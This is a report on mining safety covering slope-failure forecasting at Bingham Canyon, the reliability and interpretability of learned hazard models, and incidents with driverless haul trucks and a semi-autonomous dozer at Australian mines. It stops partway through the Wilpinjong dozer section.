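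### What the forecast missed at Bingham Canyon

Bingham Canyon, a Utah copper mine owned by Rio Tinto and run by its subsidiary Kennecott, has a pit more than 970 metres deep. Staff detected movement in the northeast wall around the beginning of 2013, according to *Assessment of historic InSAR monitoring data prior to the Manefay Slide* (Williams, Ross and colleagues, 2019), whose co-authors include people from the mine. Staff were tracking the wall with radars, extensometers and prisms, which are reflectors whose positions a surveying instrument measures. *Lessons from Kennecott Utah Copper’s Manefay Slide* (Sutherlin, 2014), the mine's own presentation, lists nine layers of monitoring, including more than 800 workers trained to look for signs of movement.

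By February the mine knew a slide was coming. *Recovering from Bingham Canyon's Record-setting 2013 Slide* (Carter, 2014) describes "threat levels" that limited or stopped access as conditions got worse. The mine also moved a power line and a communications tower and removed a visitor centre from the unstable ground. On 10 April the wall was moving two inches (about 50 mm) a day, according to *Inside Bingham Canyon* (Kosich, 2013), and managers withdrew everyone from the area around and below it. They also told the public that failure was imminent.

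About seven hours later, at 9:30 p.m., the wall came down in roughly 90 seconds. Pankow, Moore and colleagues (2014), in *Massive landslide at Utah copper mine generates wealth of geophysical data*, used seismic records to determine that a second slide followed 95 minutes after the first. Together the slides moved about 145 million tonnes. About 350 people normally worked the night shift, but nobody was hurt.

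The mine forecast that debris from the slide would cover 10% of the pit floor, but it covered 95%. The slide buried or damaged three large shovels and at least 13 haul trucks that people had left where they thought the debris wouldn't reach. If managers had cleared only the expected impact area, a crew could have been working where the debris landed.

*The 2013 Bingham Canyon mine failure* (Petley, 2017) gives an explanation from Brad Ross, who led geotechnical studies for the mine. The team had mostly dealt with wedges of rock and curved slips, and expected another. Instead, an upper block drove into a lower block that had been holding it back, and the rock moved faster and farther than anyone had planned for. Ross thinks outside experts might have questioned the team's assumption, but that perhaps no one could have foreseen such an extreme event.

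There is some reason to doubt that last point. Pankow and colleagues compared the slide with others around the world and found that its travel distance, about 2,950 metres, was within the normal range for its size. An engineer who had correctly predicted the slide's size and type would have had at least a rough warning of how far it could travel, though run-out varies a lot. *Exceptional travel distance for a Pilbara failure*, by Ross of BHP, reports that debris at an iron ore mine in Western Australia travelled 133 metres, although a standard model predicted that only one slide in 20 would travel more than 124 metres. Individual rocks went 152 metres.

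Information about the size of the moving mass may have existed years earlier. A 2010 university study used satellite radar and found movement near the top of the slope in 2008 that slowed in 2009. The mine inspected the area and added prisms. In 2018 a contractor reprocessed the images with newer methods, and the outline of the ground moving in 2008–09 broadly matched the final slide. Williams and colleagues think this outline could have led to a different view of how the slope would fail. That is possible, but the analysts in 2018 knew where to look, and the images did not clearly show the final acceleration.

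The methods used to forecast the timing of the 2013 failure worked again at the same mine in May 2021. Ergun, Cambio and colleagues report in *Back-analysis of the Bingham Canyon Mine southeast wall* that staff predicted a collapse of 19 million tonnes and evacuated safely. The 2013 case is therefore good evidence that mines can forecast when some large slopes will fail. An inspector should ask separately where the rock will go and when people may return, because anyone who had gone in to inspect the damage after the first slide in 2013 could have been caught in the second.

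### Learned forecasts and the few collapses behind them

Engineers choose which points on a wall to put into the inverse-velocity formula, whereas newer methods use data from every point to find the dangerous area. Liu, Bailey and Tordesillas (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality of Ground Motion for Early Detection of Catastrophic Slope*, score each monitored point by how unusual its movement is. Their method needs no training on past collapses, which is an advantage because there are so few collapses to train on.

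The method compares a point's displacement and velocity with those of the s points that move most like it. If dᵢ is the difference from the i-th most similar point and dₛ the largest of these differences, the basic score is

LID = −1 / [average of ln(dᵢ/dₛ)]

The score is low for a point that moves like many others, because most of the differences are tiny compared with the largest. It is high for a point that moves unlike any other, because all the differences are large and nearly equal. If the other differences are about 0.1 times the largest, the score is 0.4, and if they are about 0.9 times the largest, it is 9.5. A similar score compares the point's present velocity with its past velocities. The method converts both scores to a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. It signals a likely failure when the same place has the highest product on the slope several times in a row and that product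 is at least 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tested this method on records of four collapses at three mines, and report better precision and earlier warnings than other methods that need no training. In one example, the method isolated the site of a collapse two hours beforehand, while a simpler version also marked stable ground. Two hours may be enough to clear a bench. But with only four collapses, even a perfect result could not rule out a catch rate as low as 47%, because a method with that rate would catch all four about one time in 20.

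The 0.5 threshold is also less strict than it looks. An ordinary velocity, in the middle of an evenly spread set, has a basic score of about 1, which converts to 0.73. Two scores of 0.73 multiply to 0.53, which is over the threshold. A result of 0.53 therefore doesn't mean a 53% chance of collapse, and the warning must depend mainly on the same place staying at the top. An inspector can find this weakness because the formula is public, but could miss it in a trained network whose supplier kept the details secret.

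Researchers who work from fracture physics also have few events to test on. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2023), in *Dragon-king detection for real-time forecast of catastrophic rock slope failures*, claim considerably fewer false alarms than with a fixed velocity limit. Their real cases are three past rockslides in Switzerland and Norway, which they use to show how the method might have forecast the failures. Lei and Sornette (2026), in *A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning using complementary statistical physics-based*, combine three indicators because many slopes speed up and slow down several times before they fail.

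Komolafe, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal of Machine Learning Approach to Drifts and Stopes Damage Monitoring*, review machine-learning models for tunnels and for the large openings left by extracted ore. They conclude that these models match or beat established methods in some cases. They also give an example of misleading input. Some mines measure strain with optical fibres, whose signal also shifts with temperature. By their figures, one degree of warming changes the signal as much as a strain of about 8 millionths. If nobody corrects for this, a model could learn the temperature changes caused by the ventilation schedule and report them as rock movement.

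Rockbursts, in which highly stressed rock breaks violently out of a wall, give models a little more data to learn from, because smaller tremors are common. Marek Sikora and Łukasz Wróbel published a dataset of 2,584 shifts at two longwalls in a Polish coal mine. A strong tremor occurred in the shift after 170 of them, or 6.6%. A model that always forecast "no tremor" would be right 93.4% of the time but would never warn anyone, so overall accuracy is useless here. Strong tremors don't always cause rockbursts, so success at forecasting tremors is only indirect evidence that a model can forecast rockbursts.

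The distinction between frequent and rare events also matters for gas. If a model forecasts the methane reading ten minutes ahead, an inspector can check the forecast against the sensor 144 times a day. Outbursts, which are sudden ejections of coal and gas from the working face, are too rare to allow a daily check. A supplier that forecasts methane well has not yet shown that it can forecast outbursts.

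A model may also become less reliable when it is moved to a new mine. *Shale-Gas-Related Induced Seismicity*, a review of earthquakes caused by the gas industry, describes a model that accounted for 75% of the variation in earthquake rates in Oklahoma, but it also reports that machine-learning models in that field have major difficulty with new regions. Geology differs at least as much between mines as between those regions, so developers should test a model on a mine whose data they did not use to train it.

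### About 200 false alarms for each collapse

Suppose that one shift in 10,000 at a slope ends in a failure. A model catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other shifts. In 10,000 shifts it can expect to raise 0.95 correct alarms and about 200 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

0.95 / (0.95 + 200) ≈ 0.5%

The supplier can truthfully advertise the 95%, and the crew will still find that about 199 alarms in every 200 come to nothing. With three shifts a day, they would have to leave for no reason about every 17 days. The result depends heavily on how common failures are:

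| How often a shift ends in the event | Share of the same model's alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 6.6%, as for strong tremors in the Polish data | 77% |

If a supplier quotes the 77% from a mine with frequent tremors, the figure is no guide to a wall that has been quiet for years. The mine with the quiet wall needs the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that it can recalculate the figure using its own frequency of failures.

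An alarm that is right 0.5% of the time is still worth having. A failure in that shift is 47 times as likely after an alarm, at 0.47% instead of 0.01%, which may well justify keeping people away until an engineer has looked at the wall. If the engineer's check had the same error rates as the model and its errors were independent, about 18% of the alarms the engineer confirmed would be right, and those alarms would cover 90% of failures. However, the model and the engineer would probably rely on the same radar, so both would miss whatever it doesn't detect.

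The mine should therefore decide in advance what each kind of alarm leads to. A trigger action response plan ties each threshold to an action, such as an inspection, a bench closure or a full evacuation. *Managing Excessive Pit Wall Deformation of Weak Rock Mass* (2022) describes a mine that based such a plan on velocity. Its north wall later moved five feet in 30 days, an average of two inches a day. Bingham Canyon's wall had reached the same speed on the day it collapsed, but this mine stopped work below its wall for two years and then resumed. A speed limit is easy to check, but speed alone cannot distinguish these two walls, so the plan should also use the trend.

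By the 3/n rule, confirming that the model catches 95% of failures would require it to catch about 60 in a row. That would take about 600,000 shifts, more than any mine will collect on its own. Developers can pool past collapses from many mines, as Cabrejo-Liévano did, but to measure the false alarm rate they also need long records from walls that did not collapse.

### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

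If a forecast's past results cannot show that it is reliable, the engineer has to rely more on understanding how it was made. A readable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as the inverse-velocity line or a short list of rules about movement, rain and blasting. For a model too complex to read, developers can compute an explanation afterwards, usually a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the output.

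SHAP is a widely used method of this kind. *Dynamic Strength Prediction of Brittle Engineering Materials via Stacked Multi-Model Ensemble Learning* presents it as especially helpful in geotechnical work, where inputs affect one another. It divides the model's output f(x) into a baseline φ₀ and a contribution φⱼ from each input:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + …

SHAP calculates an input's contribution as the average change in the model's output when it adds that input to every possible combination of the others. Suppose a model gives a slope a risk score of 10 in dry weather with slow movement, 20 with rain alone, 30 with fast movement alone and 80 with both. Rain adds 10 points when movement is slow and 50 when it is fast, so its contribution is the average, 30. Fast movement adds 20 points in dry weather and 60 in rain, so its contribution is 40. The baseline of 10 and the two contributions add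 up to the model's score of 80, as the method requires.

When the rain stops, an engineer who reads "rain: 30" might expect the score to fall to 50, but it falls to 30. The attribution is correct by its own definition, but it doesn't predict how the risk will change with the weather, which is what the engineer wants to know. And because the attribution divides up the model's output, its parts would still add up to the score if the model were wrong about the slope.

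Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against relying on such explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. She also finds that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, contrary to the common belief that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples is a short set of rules about age and past offences that predicted rearrest about as accurately as a secret commercial score used by American courts.

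The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful testing matters more than an explanation. Doctors have long prescribed drugs that nobody fully understood, because trials showed that they worked. His argument is good when applied to a person detector, which testers can try on thousands of staged encounters, but much weaker for a slope forecast, since the equivalent of a drug trial would need dozens of collapses.

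Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), points out that even a simple formula can be hard to understand if its inputs are heavily processed. For example, an inspector can recompute the score from Liu and colleagues, but a value of 0.53 has no physical meaning, unlike a rate of 20 mm a day. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies best to tables of meaningful measurements. For picking out cracking rock from raw seismic recordings, there may be no readable model as accurate as a neural network.

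Experiments give reasons to be careful with attributions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the trained values inside image-recognition networks with random ones. An explanation that reflected what a network had learned should have changed completely. Some popular kinds of heat map hardly changed, though others did and passed the test. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that made clearly biased decisions on real cases but unbiased ones on the artificial cases that the explanation methods generate, so the explanations hid the bias. A mining supplier is unlikely to do this on purpose, but the experiment shows that an attribution can look reasonable even when the model is not.

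User studies have had discouraging results for both explanations and readable models. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) found that when people estimated apartment prices with a model's help, those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. None of these users were geotechnical engineers, who have training and more at stake, so the results may not carry over fully. They do show that making a model readable is not enough to ensure that users catch its errors. A mine could show its engineers past alarms, some correct and some false,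 and measure whether the explanations help them tell the difference.

For slopes, Rudin's argument is stronger. Engineers already measure meaningful quantities, the inverse-velocity method is readable, and there are too few collapses to show that a complex model is more accurate. A supplier of a complex model should have to show how many more failures the model catches than the inverse-velocity method on the same walls, at the same rate of false alarms. Until then, the mine could use the model to trigger an inspection or an evacuation, but not to cancel a warning from the inverse-velocity method or reopen a closed bench.

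### Records that let someone repeat the decision

After a collapse, or an evacuation that proved needless, an inspector has to work out what people knew and what they did with that information, which requires more than a record of the final alarm.

| What the mine keeps | What an inspector can check with it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings, with times, gaps and any corrections | Whether the measurements were sound, and whether another method gives a different answer |
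| Model version, settings and averaging period | Whether the same readings produce the same forecast again |
| Thresholds, with the author, date and reason for each change | Whether someone raised a limit to avoid stopping work |
| Every forecast and alarm, including those that came to nothing | How often the system is wrong, and whether its forecasts were converging |
| Expected size and reach of the slide, and the area cleared | Whether the closed area allowed for a larger slide |
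| Who received the alarm, what they decided and why, and when people left and returned | Whether the warning reached someone in time and led to action |

The raw readings are the easiest to lose, because they take up the most space and mine staff rarely look at them again. In 2018, analysts could study the early movement of the slope at Bingham Canyon only because someone had kept satellite images from 2008. They could not have found the outline of the slide from the conclusions of the 2010 study alone.

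The mine should also keep records of shifts without alarms. If it saves data only around alarms, an inspector cannot find the ground failures that the model missed or calculate its false alarm rate. The mine also needs a working copy of each past version of a learned model, since a retrained model may give a different score for the same readings. An explanation saved with the alarm is useful evidence of what the engineer had on the screen, but it cannot replace the readings and the model that produced it.

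People's reasons for a decision are harder to record than sensor readings. An engineer who decides that an alarm is false should write down why at the time, in one sentence such as "rain on the radar dish, prisms show no movement", because knowledge of a collapse will influence any account written after it. The inspector can then check the stated reason against the prism measurements.

A mine can test whether its records are good enough before the ground fails. Every few months, someone who was not on duty could pick one alarm and one shift without an alarm at random, then try to reproduce the forecast and the decision for each from the files alone. If the forecast differs or the reason for the decision is missing, the mine should correct the fault before relying on that model again to let people work below the slope.

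## Two incidents in which workers misread a driverless truck

Workers who approach a driverless truck, in a vehicle or on foot, have to predict what it will do. Western Australia's safety regulator has published reports on two incidents at mines in the state in which workers predicted wrongly. In 2014 a driverless truck turned across the path of a water cart, and the two collided. In 2019 two stationary trucks drove off as operators were about to climb aboard.

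### A junction that existed only in the control system

According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator on a night shift sent a driverless truck to an excavator on the pit floor. To line up under the bucket, the truck had to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop. Both were in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked the intersection on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know that the truck would turn, and tried to get out of the way on realising it, but the vehicles collided. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar and the date as 16 August 2014, more than four years before the wet-road collision there.

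A display in the water cart let the driver follow the truck's path. WorkSafe WA found that the driver was still "not fully aware" of where the truck was going, but did not explain why. The driver may not have looked at the display, or may have misread it. Either mistake would be easy to make at night on a road with no visible junction, where an oncoming truck would normally carry straight on.

The truck detected the cart, but too late. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a truck at 40 km/h takes 4.7 seconds and 32 metres to stop. If the cart was travelling at 30 km/h and didn't slow down, it would have covered 39 metres in that time, so the truck would have had to respond when they were 71 metres apart. Trucks and water carts pass much closer than that on any two-way road, and software that braked for every oncoming vehicle at that distance would keep stopping the fleet. The danger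 came from the planned turn, which was already in the control system.

### Two trucks held by other vehicles' lost signals

In the second incident, described in WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two operators to recover them manually. Staff believed that all the driverless trucks in the area had lost communications and could not resume autonomous driving, so they gave instructions to deactivate vehicles there.

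The two trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the control system had projected a protective "safety bubble" that held the trucks in place. When staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles, the bubble disappeared. The trucks resumed their last command, sounded their horns twice and drove forward. One operator got into a cab and took control. The other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

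The regulator's shorter summary, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick reproduce, dates the incident to 29 December 2019. In this version, the first truck moved when the operator was already entering the cab. The summary mentions only the second truck's horn, so it is less certain that the horn gave both operators time to react.

The staff's mistake is understandable, because a truck that has lost its own connection looks the same from outside as one that is waiting because something else has lost its connection. The term "deactivating" was also misleading, since it sounds like a way to make an area safer but here worked as a command to restart. Everything except the trailer seems to have functioned as designed, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick use the case to show why looking for broken components is not enough.

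### Exception mode, suspended mode and the horn

A truck in exception mode brakes in response to a condition such as a vehicle in its path, and can drive off by itself when the condition clears. WorkSafe WA contrasts this with suspended mode and says a truck in exception mode is unsafe to approach. The truck is stationary in both modes, so a person on the ground has to tell them apart by the indicator lights.

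The operators did not observe the lights. WorkSafe WA doesn't say what colours the lights were showing. It separately lists a lack of understanding of the modes as a cause, so looking at the lights might not have helped someone who didn't know what they meant.

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the earlier edition of ISO 17757, has a term that is more useful to someone on foot, "approach mode". A machine in this mode will not move unless someone on board intervenes, and it must have a way to show that it is in this mode. The same edition defines a mode indicator as showing whether the machine is in manual, autonomous or remote-control mode. A truck held in exception mode could therefore correctly show the light for autonomous mode, and a worker would learn what was controlling the truck but not whether it might move.

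The horn was the last protection, and it helped. But it sounds just before the truck moves, so people need time to get away. A truck that pulls off at 0.5 metres per second squared covers 5 metres in about 4.5 seconds. That is probably enough time for someone standing in front of it to step aside, but may not be for someone halfway up the ladder to climb down. When two trucks stand close together, it can also be hard to tell which horn has sounded.

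Engineers call this kind of mistake mode confusion. A person believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so expects the wrong behaviour. Sarter and Woods argued in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that people find it harder to keep track of modes when automation can change them without a direct command. Both trucks changed mode without a command from the operators beside them, and the change that released the trucks took place in another vehicle.

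People can also change a mode by accident. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a driver who was calibrating an autonomous truck in June 2014 and apparently switched it to manual without noticing. Fifteen seconds later, the truck drove up an earth bank. They also searched US records of 91,957 mining injuries and near misses and found 76 that seemed to involve automation. None involved automated mining equipment, but in most, a worker accidentally switched equipment such as a ventilation door or conveyor between manual and automatic, or didn't know which mode was on. These records suggest that mode confusion is an ordinary problem with automatic machines, though they can't show how often it happens with trucks.

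### What the workers needed to know

| Question | Water cart driver, 2014 | Operators on foot, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the truck go? | Right, across the cart's path, at an unmarked intersection | Forward, following its last command |
| Why has it stopped? | It had not stopped | Vehicles nearby had lost communications |
| What would make it restart? | Did not arise | Someone deactivating the last of those vehicles |
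| Is it safe to approach? | Not while its path crosses the cart's | No, because it was in exception mode |

Each answer fits in one sentence, and none requires explaining a model's inner workings. Attribution methods like those used for slope forecasts would not have helped, because the turn and the bubble were matters of traffic control. The same is largely true when a learned detector stops a truck. A fitter needs to know that the truck has stopped for an object and will move again if the object disappears from its sensors. An investigator, however, may later need to know why the detector classified the object as it did.

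Having the information on a screen somewhere is not enough. In 18 of the 53 driverless-truck incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick reviewed, a crewed vehicle entered a truck's assigned path, and seven of those ended in a collision. The display played a part in several:

- In January 2015 a driver approaching an intersection could not find the truck's path on the screen and zoomed out. The truck then turned towards the driver, and both vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.
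- In March 2016 a water cart driver saw a truck on the screen and judged that there was room to manoeuvre. The truck braked, its wheels locked and it hit the cart.
- In June 2019 another water cart driver, dazzled by a lighting tower at night, misread a truck's position on the map and stopped three metres from it.

In all three cases the driver had to predict the truck's path from a map while driving. A message such as "Truck 12 will turn across your lane" would give them that prediction directly. Better still, a control system that is tracking both vehicles can hold the truck before the turn until the cart has passed, so that nobody's safety depends on reading a screen. The hierarchy of controls favours holding the truck, and a clear message should serve as a backup.

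### Signals that people can use

Drivers predict what other vehicles will do partly from habit. According to METRO Magazine, a truck driver backing into an alley in Las Vegas in 2017 saw a driverless shuttle turn into the street and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, cited the manufacturer's account that the shuttle had detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. The two vehicles still collided. Even when an automated vehicle detects another vehicle, the other driver may not be able to predict what the automated one will do.

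Displays on the outside of vehicles have had mixed results on roads. *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, 2017) found that pedestrians deciding whether to cross relied mainly on familiar cues, such as the vehicle's distance, rather than on the display. Unfamiliar signals may work better in mines, which can train everyone who enters the autonomous zone, but it still makes sense to use familiar ones first. A flashing turn indicator on the truck needs almost no training, and a driver can see it without looking down.

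For people on foot, the most important signal is one that means "safe to approach". The truck should show it only when the brakes are on and only an action at the truck can release them. A dark lamp should mean "stay away", so that people stay back if a bulb blows or a connection is lost. The signal also has to be visible from where people leave their vehicles and from the foot of the ladder, in sunlight and in dust.

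The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) already defines a mode indicator more broadly than ISO does, to include statuses such as starting up or reversing. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) recommends that risk assessments cover how people approach a machine for inspection, maintenance or recovery, how they isolate it and how they select its mode. It also warns that removing the operator can create new risks for maintenance workers who must walk up to the machine.

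### Keeping the map and the ground in agreement

The 2014 collision suggests that the control system should not release a new road or intersection until someone at the site has confirmed that the signs and markers are in place. The 2015 code lists the failure to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one among the risks a mine should consider. A mine could include this rule in its traffic management plan. WorkSafe WA's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines*, a code of practice updated in August 2026, covers these plans and the design of haul roads. The hazard still concerns regulators outside the state, since the NSW Resources Regulator recirculated the case in its *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025).

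The boundaries in the control system can also be wrong when the markings on the ground are right. In May 2018 someone entered an incorrect boundary for an autonomous drill, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick. The drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working and stopped about 15 metres from a crewed drill, after workers had called the control room. At Jimblebar, Pascoe and colleagues found that trucks drove into closed areas when people in light vehicles forgot to lock those areas in the system. Anyone relying on cones or a closure should therefore get confirmation that the control system has the same boundary.

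Marking every path on the ground isn't practical, however. Beside an excavator, the system creates new lanes as the digging moves, and a lane can switch from one side of the machine to the other, too often for anyone to keep moving posts. Pascoe and colleagues describe dozer operators who were not watching their displays and found trucks coming into their work area. In these places the truck could wait outside until the dozer operator acknowledges the new lane. Fixed intersections on haul roads change less often, so the mine has little excuse for leaving them unmarked.

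### Who may restart a stopped truck

Lost communications have led to unexpected restarts more than once. Besides the 2019 near miss and the collision at Christmas Creek earlier that year, *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, reports another at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland. After communications failed, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The connection returned while the operator was on the way back, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator before the operator could move the boom. Nobody was hurt, and the state's chief inspector of coal mines said the equipment had no defects.

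The inspectorate told mines to review their procedures for starting up after communications outages. Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union wanted a stricter rule, that no vehicle should operate while a mineworker is on the ground in the area. His rule would have prevented the danger at Goonyella only if the system had received information that someone was on the ground, which a returning radio signal does not provide.

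A workable rule for restarting stopped trucks has to treat stops during which someone could have reached the truck differently from other stops. Requiring a person to restart the truck every time would be safest in theory, but trucks also stop briefly for ordinary traffic. If 100 trucks each made ten such stops a day, someone would have to clear 1,000 stops, or one every 86 seconds around the clock, and would soon be clearing them without checking.

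Walking speed gives a rough way to decide when a truck can restart automatically. A person walks about 1.5 metres a second, or 90 metres a minute. If everyone in the zone is inside a tracked vehicle and no vehicle is within 90 metres of the truck, nobody can reach it on foot in the first minute, so an automatic restart within that minute is reasonably safe. After a longer stop, or with a vehicle closer than that, a person should have to restart the truck. The same applies after any loss of communications in the area, however short, because the system no longer has reliable information about where the vehicles are or whether people have left them.

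Whoever restarts the truck also needs to know what is around it. The 2015 code lists remote restarting "without appropriate situational awareness" as a risk. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention that someone activated automated underground equipment in a closed area with several working faces while people were at another face. The check before a restart therefore has to cover everywhere the machine can go.

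In October 2018 a worker boarded a stopped autonomous truck, restarted it and drove it manually up a ramp. The truck had not yet begun to broadcast its position, so a passing driverless truck received no warning and the two collided. Nothing in the cab indicated this to the driver beforehand. A better design would keep the brakes on until the control system confirmed that it had the truck's position.

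In many industries, maintenance workers protect themselves by each putting a personal padlock on the machine's isolation switch. The machine cannot start until every worker has removed their own. A driverless truck could have an electronic lock that each worker applies before leaving their vehicle and confirms with a physical switch at the truck. If the two operators in 2019 had each applied such a lock, deactivating the last disconnected vehicle would have removed the bubble but not released the trucks.

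### Overrides that remove a protection

WorkSafe WA says one cause of the 2019 near miss was that staff could override critical safety controls. It tells mines to assess the risks wherever they allow such overrides. This leaves much to each mine's judgement, and an assessment made months earlier will not help someone who doesn't realise that a command is an override.

When someone tries to deactivate a disconnected vehicle, the software could warn "This will release trucks 14 and 17" and ask whether anyone is near them before carrying out the command. The control system already has the information for this warning, because it is using that vehicle's bubble to hold those trucks. The command should then remove the bubble but leave the trucks stopped until someone restarts them separately.

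Some overrides can do more harm than others. Anyone in the zone should be able to stop a truck, because a mistaken stop usually only wastes time, although the stop needs to be gradual on a slippery ramp. Removing a protection should require two people, one in the control room and one who can see the area. A complete ban on removing protections could be dangerous, for instance when a broken-down vehicle is blocking an escape route. The mine should also record in its override log when the protection came back on.

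Permissions work only if the software enforces them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a software error that let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a truck's load at a closed crusher. The mine should therefore test permissions after every software update by trying to bypass them.

### When more displays make people less safe

One objection is that people in mines already have too many screens and alarms. In one incident in the Western Australian records, a driver approaching a Y-shaped intersection was looking at a screen meant to prevent close encounters with driverless trucks. The screen was between the front seats, outside the normal field of view, and the vehicle came to rest about 4 metres from a driverless truck.

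Alarms cause a similar problem in control rooms. At the Northparkes mine in Australia, operators of semi-autonomous loaders had to acknowledge many fault messages that mattered only to engineers. At least once, an operator who had become used to them failed to react to a critical error. The mine then cut the number of messages. The operators also left the loaders' microphones switched off because the noise was more annoying than useful. (Supervising several machines at once makes such overload worse.)

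Better information can also encourage people to take risks. In January 2018 a light vehicle failed to give way to a driverless truck and passed less than 10 metres from it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If so, the driver predicted correctly, but the same prediction would have been unreliable on a wet road. *Assessing Situation Awareness In Automated Mining Systems To Improve Safety And Productivity*, by Codoceo-Contreras, Hassall and Lynas, links Australian incidents between 2010 and 2021 to over-trust, increased workload and lost awareness. An extra display might help workers stay aware but increase their over-trust and workload.

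The objection is a good reason to choose signals carefully, but it does not apply to most of the changes proposed here. Marking an intersection, holding a truck before a turn and preventing an automatic restart add nothing to anyone's screen. A turn indicator and a "safe to approach" light are on the truck, where people are already looking. If a cab display is necessary, it should give a single warning in the driver's line of sight, and only when a truck's path is about to cross the vehicle's own.

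A mine can check whether the signals work by showing workers trucks in different modes and asking whether each one might move. If 30 workers judge ten scenes each and none wrongly calls a truck safe, the 3/n rule supports only the claim that fewer than about 10% of workers would make that mistake in similar scenes. Here n is 30 workers, not 300 answers, because one worker's ten answers are not independent. At least one scene should show a truck waiting because another vehicle has lost its signal, the situation staff misjudged in 2019.

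## The Wilpinjong dozer collision and the limits of human supervision

Many mines count on a remote supervisor to step in when workers misjudge a machine. At Wilpinjong, an open-cut coal mine in New South Wales, two people were in the control room on 27 May 2019 when a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into an excavator with an operator in its cab. Neither stopped the dozer. Its control system stopped it about 14 seconds after the first contact, because its tracks were slipping.

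### What happened in slot 16

The dozers at Wilpinjong push away the rock that covers the coal. Each works in its own lane, or slot, and reverses to the back of the bench after every push. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the dozers' zone was about 300 metres long and 135 metres wide, with 30 slots. One operator in a trailer could run up to four dozers. The operator drove the first push in a slot by remote control, and the dozer then repeated it for up to 12 passes before someone had to reconnect to it.

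The method also needs a crewed excavator to clear loose rock from the back of the bench, where the dozers reverse. The mine's procedures called for an earth bank between the excavator and the active slots. When the shift began, the excavator operator saw a bank behind slot 16. Later that morning a supervisor sent him to work on top of the highwall, the rock face behind the bench.

After his lunch break, the excavator operator discussed the afternoon's work with the trainee running the dozers and the experienced operator giving the training. Nobody mentioned which slots the three working dozers were in, and he believed they had all moved south. At 1.30 p.m. he started at the northern end, scraping loose rock from the face and adding it to the bank behind him. The bank ended at slot 16. He was facing the wall when he passed the end of it, and a heap of excavated material hid the dozer in that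 slot.

The dozer was reversing at about 7 km/h when it hit the 120-tonne excavator and pushed it 1.5 metres sideways into the foot of the highwall. It kept reversing towards its programmed position and hit the excavator several more times. The control system stopped the dozer after its tracks had slipped for five seconds. The excavator operator was unhurt, but the collision wrecked his ladder and he needed help to get out.

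He was also lucky. Wilpinjong had used larger excavators for this work in the past, and investigators found that the cab of the smaller model stood at about the same height as the ripper box on the back of the dozer. The dozer stopped because its control system detected slipping tracks, not a collision. A pickup would have resisted the dozer far less than the 120-tonne excavator did, so the tracks might never have slipped and the dozer might not have stopped.

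### The excavator was missing from the map

A supervisor needs information that shows the danger. At Wilpinjong, neither the dozers nor the control room had the excavator's position. The mine had not fitted the excavator with Caterpillar MineStar, the dozers' positioning system. The excavator carried a different system, Leica MineOPS, but a damaged boom sensor had disabled it.

Even a working Leica unit might not have raised an alarm. The Leica system sounded an alarm when a fitted vehicle crossed a boundary around the outside of the zone. The Caterpillar boundary, just inside that one, stopped dozers from leaving. Both machines stayed inside the zone, so neither boundary was relevant to the collision. A working unit could at least have shown the excavator on the control room's overhead map.

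Each dozer also had four cameras, three facing forwards and one facing backwards. The main screen showed all four views from whichever dozer the operator had selected, and a small side panel showed two views from each of the others. Staff had not reset the cameras that covered the whole area, and the view from those cameras had to share a screen with the Leica display. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that the control room had a view of the approaching collision, but not in a form that helped the supervisor notice it. They call the failure to notice "entirely understandable".

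### Watching three dozers while repairing one

Just before the collision, the trainee was watching a second dozer. A third dozer then stopped pushing, and the trainee switched to it to find the fault. The dozer in slot 16 had reported no fault.

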